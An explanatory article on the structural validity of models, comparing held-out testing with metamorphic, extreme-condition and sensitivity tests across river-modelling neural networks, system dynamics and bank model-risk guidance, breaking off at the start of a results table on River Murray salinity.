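# Structural validity of AI evaluations: do models that fit benchmarks respond to inputs plausibly?

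## What structural validity means and why test scores do not establish it

Structural validity is the degree to which a model's behaviour, or its inner workings, fits what people already know about the thing it models. The term comes from computer simulation and environmental modelling, where models estimate things like the salt in a river or the growth of a forest. Modellers in these fields consider it alongside a more familiar check, which measures the finished model's errors on held-out data, meaning data not used to develop it. A model can do well on that check and still respond implausibly to its inputs. For example, a river model might forecast next week's flow accurately yet predict less water whenever someone increases the rainfall input.

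AI developers rely heavily on held-out data. They score neural networks (models whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights) on examples kept out of training, and they compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. In machine learning, "validation" has largely come to mean this kind of testing. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (Camacho, 2025) contrasts this usage with classical statistics, where validating a model often meant checking that its parameters were stable and unlikely to be a product of chance. Neither kind of validation checks whether the model responds to a changed input as the real system would.

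### Three kinds of validity

For neural networks, Maier, Humphrey and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Validation Framework and R-Package for Artificial Neural Network Models*, set out three separate checks. (Theirs is a draft of the paper that later work cites as Humphrey and colleagues, 2017.) They start from the usual assumption that some real function links inputs to output:

y = f(x, θ) + ε

Here y is the quantity to predict, x the inputs, θ the parameters, and ε a random error that stands for natural variation and faulty measurement.

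*Replicative validity* means that the model has captured the relationship in its training data. It is checked by examining the residuals, the gaps between observed and predicted values. If f has captured everything systematic, the residuals should look like ε. Under ordinary least-squares fitting, they should average zero, be evenly spread, show no correlation from one to the next and follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Residuals that stay positive for a month and then negative for a month suggest that the model lacks an input or is too simple, though the assumptions about the noise may also be wrong.

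A model has *predictive validity* if it performs well on held-out data. Maier, Humphrey and colleagues say this test is meant to check that the model generalises over the range of the data used to fit it, and they advise modellers to make the held-out data representative of the training data. A good score is therefore evidence about how the model performs on cases like those in the training data.

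*Structural validity* means that the model is plausible given what people know about the system independently of the model. According to the same paper, environmental modellers who used neural networks generally skipped this check. The paper applies all three checks to networks for river salinity and water turbidity.

The paper traces the three kinds of validity to a 1993 paper by Power and to Gass (1983), *Decision-Aiding Models*, an operations researcher's review of models that inform government policy. Oren (1981), in *Concepts and Criteria to Assess Acceptability of Simulation Studies*, had already defined the first two and credited the third to the simulation theorist Bernard Zeigler. The names also vary. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, uses "conceptual validity", Biondi and colleagues (2012) use "scientific validation", and predictive validity is also called "operational"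 or "performance" validation.

The definitions have changed since Zeigler's originals, which Troitzsch quotes in *Validating Simulation Models*. Zeigler called a model replicatively valid if it matches data already collected, and predictively valid if it matches data before anyone has collected them, a stricter test than holding out part of an existing dataset. He called a model structurally valid if it "truly reflects the way in which the real system operates", which concerns the model's internal workings. Maier, Humphrey and colleagues require only that the relationship between inputs and output be plausible. Structural validity can therefore refer to a model's *response* (how the output changes when an input changes) or its *mechanism* (the computation that produces the output), and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about the other.

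### How equal scores can hide different models

A model can predict well and still respond badly to changes in its inputs. Maier, Humphrey and colleagues attribute this mostly to equifinality, a hydrologists' term for when different parameter values or model structures fit the data about equally well. An example with two inputs is enough to show this.

Let x1 and x2 be the rainfall at two gauges that stand side by side, and y the level of a river. In all the data, x2 equals x1. Model A is y = x1, and Model B is y = 3·x1 − 2·x2.

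| x1 | x2 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The first two rows are typical of the data, and the models agree exactly on them because 3·x1 − 2·x1 is x1. They also agree on the held-out data because the gauges match there too. In the last row, only x2 has changed, rising by 1. Model A's output stays the same, while model B's falls by 2.

Every model of the form y = (1 + k)·x1 − k·x2 fits the data perfectly, including A (k = 0) and B (k = 2). The data determine the sum of the two coefficients, which is 1, but not their individual values, and more data of the same kind would not determine them either.

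The example still holds if the gauges don't match perfectly. The predictions of A and B differ by twice the gap between the gauges. If that gap is usually around 0.01, the predictions usually differ by around 0.02, and ordinary measurement error in the river level would hide the difference.

Real networks have far more weights than this, and often more inputs that overlap. In *Exploding the myths*, Maier, Galelli and colleagues (2023) warn against adding inputs freely, because when inputs correlate, more combinations of parameter values give similar performance. They report many cases in which networks with similar scores on held-out data had captured very different relationships, some consistent with what is known about the system and some contradicting it.

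There is a reasonable argument that a model used only for prediction does not need structural validity. In 1693 Edmund Halley used parish records from Breslau to make a table of how many people were alive at each age. From it he could estimate the chance that a person of a given age would die within the year, and so price a life annuity, without a theory of why people die. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, conclude from this example that "prediction requires no physics". Maier, Humphrey and colleagues partly agree. They rank replicative and predictive validity highest for models meant for forecasting, and structural validity highest for models meant to give understanding, but they want all three considered in both cases.

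Forecasting conditions change. A forecaster could use model B for years without harm, until the second gauge jams at a high reading and the model predicts a falling river during a storm. Halley's table has the same limit. It could be used to price an annuity, but a town council could not have used it to estimate how many lives a cleaner water supply would save.

### Turning prior knowledge into tests

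To detect the flaw in model B before the gauge jams, someone has to know something about rivers that is not in the data. It is enough to know that more rain at one gauge should not lower the river, even without knowing the correct river level for x1 = 5 and x2 = 6.

Software testers call this kind of check a metamorphic test. The tester takes an input, changes it in a controlled way, runs the model on both versions, and checks whether the two outputs are related as predicted. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer for either version. Prior knowledge about how the output should respond to a change in the input comes in several forms, and each provides a test.

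| What people know | Example for a river model | Metamorphic test |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | More rain does not lower the flow | Raise the rain once; the flow must not fall |
| Monotonic shape | The flow keeps rising as rain increases | Raise the rain in ten steps; no step may bring a dip |
| Rough size | In a wet catchment of 100 km², 1 mm of rain adds 100,000 m³ of water | Add 1 mm; the extra flow should be of that order, not a thousand times smaller |
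| Bounds | The river cannot gain more water than fell | Add rain; the total extra flow must lie between zero and the amount added |
| Conservation | Water that enters the catchment leaves it or stays in it | Add rain; the changes in flow, evaporation and storage must sum to the amount added |
| No change | The numbering of the gauges has no effect on the river | Renumber the gauges; the output must stay the same |

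The forms differ in how much they require of the tester. The sign of a response is often common knowledge, while estimating its rough size takes a calculation and some idea of the losses. Conservation requires the most, and a tester can check it only if the model reports every place the water can go. If a model outputs only flow, the tester can check it against the bounds but not the full balance.

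Modellers used checks like these long before anyone applied the software testers' term to neural networks. Rykiel lists extreme-condition tests, which check that outputs stay plausible for unlikely combinations of factors, and sensitivity analysis, which varies inputs or parameters in a controlled way and measures the change in output. In sensitivity analysis, relationships in the real system should also appear in the model. For forest growth models, Vanclay and Skovsgaard (1997) ask whether a model is biologically realistic and predicts sensible responses to management, such as felling some of the trees.

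In machine learning, the closest method to a test of structural validity is the contrastive evaluation, a term used by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The tester builds matched sets, each made of one base input and several altered copies, and scores the model on how its outputs within each set relate, such as how similar they are or how they rank. These comparisons can reveal bad responses that an average over the whole test set can hide.

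All of these tests assume that the altered input makes sense. Raising x2 while keeping x1 fixed describes a day on which two neighbouring gauges disagree, which can happen. Raising a river's level while keeping its flow fixed may describe an impossible situation, and a strange output there would be weak evidence against the model.

### What a pass is worth

The sign test rules out most of the two-gauge family, but infinitely many members pass, and their predictions still differ. Model B fails because more rain at the second gauge lowers its prediction for the river. Every model with k from −1 to 0 passes, including Model A, the model that averages the gauges (y = ½·x1 + ½·x2), and the model that ignores the first gauge entirely (y = x2).

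Maier, Humphrey and colleagues state that structural validation can expose physically implausible models but cannot show whether a model has learned the correct underlying relationship.

The more easily a bad model could pass a test, the less a pass should raise anyone's confidence. *Testing and validating environmental models* argues that only strict tests, which invalid models are unlikely to pass, can convince a rational sceptic, and that even a 10% false-positive rate can badly weaken the result. Suppose one candidate model in ten is sound, every sound model passes, and 10% of the unsound ones pass too. Of 100 candidates, 10 sound models and 9 unsound ones pass, so a model that passes has only a 53% chance of being sound. If only 1% of unsound models pass, that chance rises to about 92%.

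By this measure, a single sign test is weak. A model whose response to an input had a random sign would pass half the time. Only about one such model in a thousand would pass ten independent sign tests, but a fitted model's responses are rarely independent. In the two-gauge family, the coefficients must sum to 1, so at least one must be positive and half of the sign test is almost guaranteed to pass.

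A failure is stronger evidence than a pass, but only as strong as the knowledge behind the test. Rykiel describes modellers who spent two months re-analysing a model before they found that they had misread the data and the model was not at fault. Prior knowledge can also be wrong. A model that violates conservation of mass is wrong, but one that contradicts an expert's hunch about an ecosystem may have picked up something the expert missed.

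### Response and mechanism

A tester can measure a model's response without access to its weights, by changing inputs and reading outputs. These measurements do not establish the mechanism, because different computations can give the same response. For example, one program can add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another computes n(n + 1)/2. Both return the same answer for every n, so an observer cannot determine which program is running from inputs and outputs alone.

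Simulation models built from explicit assumptions raise the same problem. Troitzsch describes a simulation of the teaching staff at about 150 grammar schools in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate between 1950 and 1990. In 1950 nearly every school had mostly male or mostly female teachers, but by the early 1970s the staffs had mixed. The model reproduced this change with three assumptions: men and women had equal overall chances of filling a vacancy, men stayed in post about twice as long, and a school's chance of receiving a new woman rose only mildly with the share of women already there. But the staffs actually mixed because most small towns could not afford separate schools for girls and boys, so the pupils mixed first and the teachers followed. Troitzsch calls the simulation "a nice prediction", or at least a good reconstruction of the past, "but a poor explanation".

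The school model also shows how a wrong mechanism can lead to wrong predictions. If the towns had been rich enough to keep separate schools, the staffs might well have stayed apart, but the model would still have predicted mixing because it has no input for the towns' budgets.

Evidence about a model's mechanism does not establish how the model responds to inputs either. Rykiel notes that a model can rest on sound theory and still predict inaccurately. For example, its equations may be right but its evaporation rate wrong by half. A complete account of the computation would in principle be enough to predict the response, but an investigator usually identifies only one part of a large model that does something sensible, and other parts may override it.

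Even that is hard with neural networks. Some hydrologists have looked for physical sub-processes in individual hidden nodes, the units between a network's inputs and its output. Maier, Humphrey and colleagues doubt that this works in general, because a network tends to spread each process over several nodes and to use each node for parts of several processes. They recommend estimating how strongly each input affects the output, either by varying the inputs or by combining the network's weights. Their structural validation therefore largely checks how the output responds to the inputs, and a network could pass it while computing its answers through steps that don't correspond to physical processes in the river.

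### Shortcuts and underspecification

Machine learning researchers arrived at related problems under names of their own, and two papers from 2020 gave those names wide currency.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding test conditions. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task, since the network could use shape, position, or the number of white pixels, which is lower for the smaller moons. Held-out pictures with the same layout cannot show which rule the network learned. When the researchers broke the link between position and category,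 the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had relied on position. Moving a star across the picture is a "no change" metamorphic test.

The paper also describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did well on scans from the hospitals in its data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

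In the stars and moons example, however, shape is the right criterion because people intend it to be, whereas a river modeller's prior knowledge comes from laws of nature. Geirhos and colleagues grant that which rule counts as the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Tests of language models often rest on such intentions, and people can disagree about them in a way that they cannot about the conservation of water.

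D'Amour and colleagues address a different weakness. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with equally good held-out performance. They compare this to a set of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which describes the two-gauge family exactly. If the data alone caused a model's defects, two models trained in the same way should share them. To test this, the researchers retrained models while changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights. Held-out scores barely changed, but the models differed on stress tests (inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour). This happened in every application they tried, including medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

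The remedy depends on whether the held-out score favours the wrong model or fails to distinguish it from the right one. Some networks that diagnose skin cancer have relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. Those marks carry real information about the diagnosis, so a model that ignores them scores lower on held-out data from the same dataset, and selecting by score favours the wrong model. Models A and B, however, score equally well, so a modeller who knows about rain can insist on A without losing accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that such requirements need not reduce held-out performance, and Maier, Galelli and colleagues expect much the same of networks trained with physical constraints.

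### A second meaning, from psychological testing

Structural validity has a different meaning in psychology, where a test is structurally valid if its scores reflect the internal structure of the trait it measures. For example, if anxiety consists of worry and bodily tension, answers to an anxiety questionnaire should fall into those two groups. Petersen (2024) lists this as "factorial (structural) validity" in *Validity*, a textbook chapter on psychological assessment.

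Some work on AI evaluation has adopted the psychologists' sense of structural validity. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) presents a validity framework for AI benchmarks. It defines structural validity as whether an evaluation captures the structure of the construct, meaning the abstract quality, such as mathematical reasoning, that it is supposed to measure. It defines predictive validity as whether an evaluation's results predict later outcomes. Both terms describe a test in this usage, whereas modellers use them to describe a model. A benchmark whose sub-scores match the components of reasoning may be structurally valid in the psychologists' sense, but nobody can infer from this how a particular model's answers would change if a question changed.

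## Structural tests for simulation models and bank models

System dynamics and banking both have written procedures for checking a model's structure. System dynamics, which the engineer Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the late 1950s, simulates how quantities build up and run down over time. Its models consist of stocks (such as the goods in a warehouse), flows that fill and drain them, and feedback, where the level of a stock affects its own flows. Companies and governments use these models to compare policies before adopting one. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold against losses, and bank supervisors publish guidance on how to check those models.

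In 1980 Forrester and Peter Senge published a list of tests for system dynamics models. *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper, counts 17 of them. Barlas arranged many of these tests into a sequence in *Model validation in System Dynamics* (1994) and returned to the subject in a longer article, *Formal aspects of model validity and validation in system dynamics* (1996).

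Barlas distinguishes two kinds of structural test. In *direct structure tests*, the modeller compares each equation with what people know about the real system, without running the model. In *structure-oriented behaviour tests*, the modeller runs the whole model and looks for behaviour that would reveal a faulty equation.

### Checking the equations one at a time

A small warehouse model can illustrate both. It has three equations, which the computer works through once a week:

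shipments = demand

deliveries = demand + (400 − stock) / 4

next week's stock = stock + deliveries − shipments

The buyer wants to keep 400 units in stock, so each week they order enough to meet demand plus a quarter of any shortfall. Demand is about 100 units a week. In the company's records, stock has always stayed between 300 and 450 units, and the model reproduces those records well.

The modeller first checks whether the buyer really orders this way (Forrester and Senge's "structure verification"). Much of the information about structure is in people's heads, so *Model Structure Tests and the Soap Industry Model*, a textbook case, relies on what senior managers in marketing, sales and manufacturing know about their business. The modeller also compares constants such as the 4 with purchasing records, and the equations with published knowledge of similar systems.

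The next test is dimensional consistency, which means that both sides of an equation must have the same units. Deliveries and demand are in units per week, but 400 − stock is in units, so the second equation balances only if the 4 is a number of weeks. The 4 does represent weeks, and it sets how quickly the buyer makes up a shortfall. Barlas does not let a modeller pass this test by adding a scaling constant with no real-world meaning.

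The last direct test puts extreme values into a single equation. Suppose the warehouse is empty and no deliveries arrive. The first equation still gives shipments of 100 units, so it must be wrong. This test requires little prior knowledge, because anyone can tell that a warehouse with no stock will ship nothing, even though few people could say exactly how many units it will ship in an ordinary week.

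### Running the model under extreme conditions

The modeller can find the same fault without reading the equations by simulating a strike that stops the supplier's deliveries while customers still want 100 units a week. The table compares the original model with a corrected one, in which shipments equal the smaller of demand and the goods available.

| Weeks since the strike began | Stock, original model | Stock, corrected model |
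|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −100 | 0 |
| 6 | −200 | 0 |

The two models agree exactly until week 5, when the original model fails by shipping more goods than are in stock. They also agree on every week in the company's records, another case of equifinality, because the stock never fell low enough to limit shipments.

The corrected model has another fault that the strike test does not reveal. If a cancelled contract leaves the warehouse with 1,000 units, the second equation gives deliveries of 100 + (400 − 1,000) / 4, or −50. The model sends 50 units back to the supplier, which is wrong unless the supplier accepts returns. Because a model can pass one extreme-condition test and fail another, modellers choose conditions that push each flow to its limits.

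Statistics on the records could even lead a modeller to the faulty equation. Shipments in the records follow demand whatever the stock, so a regression would find no effect of stock on shipments, and the modeller might leave stock out. Mass and Senge argue against choosing variables this way in *Alternative Tests for the Selection of Model Variables*. They say the statistical test measures whether the data are useful for estimating a variable's effect, not whether the model needs the variable. They recommend looking at how the variable changes the behaviour of the whole model. Here, leaving stock out of the equation makes the warehouse's simulated stock negative.

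Barlas lists three more tests that involve running the model:

- *Behaviour sensitivity.* The modeller finds the parameters that strongly affect the model's behaviour and asks whether the real system would be as sensitive to them. If the buyer makes up shortfalls over 2 weeks instead of 4, a shortfall of 100 units shrinks to 25 after two weeks instead of about 56. That is plausible. If the same change made the stock swing wildly, the modeller would need to explain why.
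- *Modified-behaviour prediction.* Sometimes data exist for an altered version of the real system, such as a sister warehouse that switched to monthly orders. The modeller makes the same alteration in the model and checks whether its behaviour changes in the same way.
- *Boundary adequacy.* The model may leave out something that matters. Customers who find the warehouse empty may not come back, but the model takes demand as given. The modeller can add this link and see whether the conclusions change. The simulation of German school staffs in the previous section would fail such a test, because it had no place for the towns' budgets.

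Of these tests, modified-behaviour prediction gives the most independent evidence, because it compares the model with something that happened and not only with what someone expects. It is also the hardest to arrange, since few companies run a second warehouse differently just to test a model.

### Right for the right reasons

In Barlas's procedure, the modeller compares the model's output with history only after the structure has passed its tests, because Barlas considers a good match meaningless before then. If a structure test fails, the modeller must revise the equations, not just adjust parameters until the output looks right. In the final comparison, Barlas cares more about whether the model reproduces trends and cycles than whether it matches each week's figure, because people use these models to set long-term policy. Machine learning developers, by contrast, usually start with the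 score on held-out data.

The reason for this order is that system dynamics models are meant to represent causes. Barlas distinguishes causal models, which he calls "causal-descriptive", from purely correlational ones. A correlational model describes which inputs go along with which outputs, so it only has to match the observed output. A causal model is also a theory of how the system works, so a critic can refute it by showing that one equation contradicts a known causal relationship, even if the output fits the data perfectly. System dynamics modellers call this principle "right behavior for the right reasons". In later lecture slides, Barlas (2016) again says that the credibility of causal-descriptive models depends on the adequacy of their internal relations.

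A neural network trained on records is a correlational model, but people sometimes use it to answer causal questions. Suppose the warehouse company trains a network to predict sales from deliveries. The buyer orders more before busy weeks, so large deliveries go along with high sales, and the network learns to predict well from this pattern. That is enough for a manager who is planning next week's staffing. But suppose another manager raises the deliveries input, sees the predicted sales go up, and orders extra stock to increase sales. This manager is treating a correlation as a cause, and will probably end up with a full warehouse.

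Whether the network needs to be right for the right reasons therefore depends on the decision. A correlational rain forecast is enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella, because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. But when the decision changes one of the model's inputs, or something the inputs stand for, the model has to respond to that change as the real system would. Barlas's standard for causal models then applies, however the developers built the model. This extends his argument, but it follows from his rule that nobody can test a model's validity without reference to its purpose.

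That rule also leaves room for judgement, which critics of system dynamics disliked. Barlas and Carpenter (1987), in *A Fundamental Philosophy of Science Question and Validation of System Dynamics Models*, report that most criticism of these models concerned the lack of formal, "objective", quantitative validation. Barlas replies that a model is more or less useful for a purpose and never simply true, so formal tests can inform a judgement of the model but can't replace it. He also doubts that significance tests would help. These tests usually start from the hypothesis that the model and the real system have the same average, or the same value of some other measure. Rejecting that hypothesis is strong evidence against the model, but failing to reject it is only weak evidence in favour, since almost any model would pass with little data.

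The critics still have a point, because a procedure that rests on judgement is easy to skip. Barlas (1996) complained in his abstract that the field had put little explicit effort into validation. Sterman, the head of MIT's system dynamics group, remarked in his 2002 prize lecture, *All models are wrong*, that "many important tests are simply never done".

### Conceptual soundness in banks

Banks have a stronger reason to do the tests, because supervisors look at the results. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It made "conceptual soundness" a core element of model validation, alongside ongoing monitoring and comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes, so a credit model that predicted defaults well still needed a defensible design.

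On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps conceptual soundness as one of three components of validation. Reviewers assess and document the model's design, including its assumptions, its data and the judgements behind it, and how the developers built and tested it. The second component, outcomes analysis, compares outputs with what happened. The third is monitoring the model in use, as products, customers and markets change.

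The agencies call the reviewers' task "effective challenge". Reviewers need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Barlas's scheme, in which the modeller does the testing, has no counterpart to the requirement for standing. A reviewer's finding that a model responds absurdly to falling house prices does little good if the head of lending can ignore it.

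SR 26-2 states that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical for others. This is a sensible concession for neural networks, because a network with a million weights has no theory written into it for a reviewer to evaluate. But benchmarking is a poor substitute for a structural test, since two models trained on the same loans may agree closely because both learned the same shortcut.

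The new guidance also has less force and a narrower scope. According to Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, the 2011 text had no size threshold, but the agencies expect the new one to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

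In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in a statement known as SS1/23. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) took effect in May 2024 and applies to firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It is more specific than the US text about what a review contains:

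- **Design.** The choice of variables and modelling technique should be conceptually sound, with support from published research or accepted industry practice where possible.
- **Testing.** Developers test the model on past data from a variety of economic conditions and on plausible future scenarios. They also vary its inputs and parameters to find the limits within which it performs acceptably.
- **Independent review.** Validators who had no part in building the model, and who report to different managers, examine the theory, the data and the developers' sensitivity analysis, and run further tests where necessary.
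- **Documentation.** An outside expert should be able to understand from it how the model works and to reproduce its results.

The scenario tests come closest to Barlas's behaviour tests. For example, a bank may have developed a mortgage model while house prices were rising. The model's predictions for those years may be excellent, but a validator can enter a 20% fall in prices and look at the predicted defaults. If predicted defaults go down, the model has failed a sign test. SS1/23 does not list which responses are plausible, so the bank has to supply that knowledge itself.

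The authority also defines a model's "operating boundaries" as the range of the data used to estimate it, including how the variables moved together in those data. In the example of the two rain gauges, readings of 5 and 6 are each within the normal range, but the pair is outside the boundaries because the gauges had always matched. A check of one input at a time would miss this.

Banks often correct a model's output by hand when they know it is wrong. The authority allows such adjustments, but expects firms to consider whether repeated adjustments for the same problem indicate a flaw in the model's design. Barlas similarly objects to adjusting parameters after a failed structure test, because this improves the output without fixing the fault.

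SS1/23 has changed less than the US guidance. In April 2026 the authority added that its expectations are not conditions for approving a bank's internal models (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2026). The same month, its *LIAF01/26* (2026) extended the statement to these firms' stress-test models, which estimate how a bank would fare in a severe recession.

### Machine learning and generative AI in the bank rules

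US and UK supervisors differ in which kinds of AI their guidance covers. The US guidance, SR 26-2, covers ordinary machine learning, but a footnote excludes generative AI (which produces text, images or code) and agentic AI (which carries out tasks with some independence), on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applicants but not a language model that summarises their applications for a loan officer. The agencies leave each bank to determine suitable controls for tools outside the guidance through its own risk management.

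The UK statement, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023), makes no such exception. According to its summary page, its principles apply to every type of model that informs business decisions, regardless of technology. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative inputs and outputs, so it seems to cover a language model that informs lending decisions. Under SS1/23, firms rating a model's complexity should consider, where necessary, how far people can predict and explain its decisions, and a higher rating brings closer review.

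It is less clear that the principles work for such models. In October 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) discussed this with 21 firms (*The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). In its slides for the meetings, it asked whether firms' frameworks under SS1/23 were sufficient for the risks of AI and machine learning (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2025).

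US examiners are scrutinizing banks' use of generative AI despite the exclusion. When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they announced plans to request information from banks about their use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In June 2026 CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that supervisors were relying on existing frameworks for AI, including model risk management. By October they were asking what limits banks place on AI agents, who approves the agents' actions and how a bank can shut them down, according to the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank could answer all these questions about control well without knowing whether a spelling mistake in an applicant's letter would change its language model's credit recommendation.

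### Which tests work on a neural network

Some of the tests from both fields need equations that a person can read. Others need only a model that the tester can run.

| Test | What the tester needs | Use on a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Structure verification | Readable equations | None |
| Parameter verification | Constants with a real-world meaning | None |
| Dimensional consistency | Equations with units | None |
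| Extreme conditions in one equation | Readable equations | None |
| Extreme conditions in the whole model | A model to run | Direct, through the inputs |
| Behaviour sensitivity | A model to run | Direct, but varying inputs instead of parameters |
| Modified-behaviour prediction | A model to run and data from an altered system | Direct |
| Boundary adequacy | A way to add what is missing | Partial; adding an input means retraining |
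| Conceptual soundness | Design documents and, ideally, a theory | Partial; covers the choice of data and inputs |
| Outcomes analysis | A model to run and real outcomes | Direct, but tests prediction and not structure |

Varying inputs instead of parameters limits what a tester can check. Barlas varies parameters because each one stands for something, such as the number of weeks a buyer takes to make up a shortfall. A single weight in a network has no such meaning, so nobody can say how the real system would respond to a matching change. The tester can change only the network's inputs. If a network predicts the warehouse's stock from past demand alone, the tester cannot simulate a strike that stops deliveries, because the network has no input for them.

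A neural network's failures are also harder to interpret. When the warehouse model ships goods it does not have, the modeller can find the faulty equation and correct it. When a network makes the same mistake, the failure does not show which weights to correct. It also does not show that the network responds badly in ordinary weeks, because training on ordinary weeks does little to determine what a network does during a strike. A sensible answer under extreme conditions is equally poor evidence about ordinary ones. Testers of neural networks therefore also need to try moderate changes, of the size that users will ask about. These tests require more prior knowledge, because anyone can say that an empty warehouse should ship nothing, but only someone who knows the business can say what should happen when deliveries fall by a tenth.

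## Neural networks for river salinity and water treatment

Water engineers often know whether a higher flow should raise or lower the salt level in a river, and what an extra dose of a treatment chemical should do to cloudy water. Maier, Humphrey and colleagues used this knowledge to test small neural networks on two problems, and also checked the networks for replicative and predictive validity.

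The first problem is to forecast the salinity of the River Murray at Murray Bridge, South Australia, 14 days ahead. The networks have three inputs, all measured upstream: the salinity at Waikerie, the salinity at Mannum (which is closer to Murray Bridge), and the flow at Lock 7. The second problem is to predict the turbidity (cloudiness) of water after treatment with alum, a chemical that helps remove fine particles. The inputs are the alum dose and four properties of the untreated water: turbidity, pH, colour, and absorbance of ultraviolet light, which indicates how much dissolved organic matter the water contains.

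For each problem, the researchers trained 75 networks, five from random starting points at each size from 1 to 15 hidden nodes. They picked three that did well on held-out data and examined how they responded to inputs. Because they examined only three, the study can show that a network with a good score may respond implausibly, but not how many of the 75 did.

### Five ways to measure an input's effect

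All the networks have the same form. Each hidden node multiplies the inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the sum through tanh, an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero and flattens out at −1 and 1. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden nodes, plus another constant:

h_j = tanh(b_j + Σ_i w_ij·x_i)

O = c + Σ_j v_j·h_j

Here w_ij is the weight from input i to hidden node j, and v_j is the weight from that node to the output. An input affects the output through each hidden node, and some of these paths may raise the output while others lower it. The researchers used five methods to estimate each input's overall effect. The first three use only the weights, and the last two run the network on data.

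1. *Garson's method.* At each hidden node, take the sizes of the incoming weights, ignoring their signs, and work out each input's share of the total. Multiply that share by the size of the node's outgoing weight, add up the results across nodes, and convert them to percentages. Without signs, opposing paths add up when they should cancel, and the result has no direction.
2. *Connection weights.* Multiply the two weights along each path, keep the signs, and add: CW_i = Σ_j w_ij·v_j. To get a percentage, divide by the total size of these sums over all inputs. This gives a direction, but it treats every node as a straight line.
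3. *Modified connection weights.* Do the same, but pass the incoming weights through the curve first: MCW_i = Σ_j tanh(w_ij)·v_j. This limits the influence of very large weights. It still ignores the constants and the input values, which also affect how far a node has flattened out.
4. *The Profile method.* Move one input from its minimum to its maximum in steps of 1%, with all the others at their minimum. Repeat with the others at their first quartile, median, third quartile and maximum. This gives five curves, and the input's importance depends on how far the median of the five rises or falls.
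5. *Partial derivatives.* At each observation in the data, calculate the slope of the output with respect to each input: ∂O/∂x_i = Σ_j w_ij·(1 − h_j²)·v_j. The factor 1 − h_j² is the slope of the tanh curve at that point, which is 1 in the middle and close to 0 where the curve is flat. To get a percentage, take the root mean square of the slopes, which again removes the signs.

All five concern the response, including the three that read the weights.

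### A network small enough to check by hand

A made-up network with two inputs shows how these methods can disagree. Let S be the salinity upstream and F the flow, both rescaled so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The output O is the forecast salinity downstream, also rescaled:

h1 = tanh(2S − F)

h2 = tanh(0.5S + 0.5F)

O = h1 − 2·h2

More salt upstream should raise the forecast, and more flow should lower it, because it dilutes the salt. The connection weights agree:

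CW_S = 2 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1

CW_F = −1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −2

Now take a day when the upstream salinity is one standard deviation above average and the flow is average, so S = 1 and F = 0. Then h1 = tanh(2) = 0.964 and h2 = tanh(0.5) = 0.462, and the tanh slopes are 0.071 and 0.786. The partial derivative for salinity is

∂O/∂S = 2 × 0.071 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.786 × (−2) = −0.65

On that day, more salt upstream *lowers* the forecast, because the first node has almost flattened out and adds little to the output, while the second still reduces it. At S = 0 and F = 0, both tanh slopes are 1, so the derivative equals the connection weight.

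A profile for S, with F held at 0, shows the whole pattern:

| S | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0.52 | −0.04 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.04 | −0.52 |

The forecast rises with salinity only within about half a standard deviation of the average. It falls overall across the whole range, although the connection weight is positive. The methods also give very different estimates of salinity's importance: 56% by Garson's method, 33% by connection weights and 2% by modified connection weights.

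### Salt in the River Murray

The daily salinity data run from December 1986 to April 1998. The researchers trained the networks on the first five and a half years and held out the rest. They measured errors in EC units, which are based on how well the water conducts electricity. Salinity averaged 608 EC units in the held-out years.

| Weights | Hidden nodes | Training error | Held-out error | Held-out error after refitting |
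|---|---|---|---|---|
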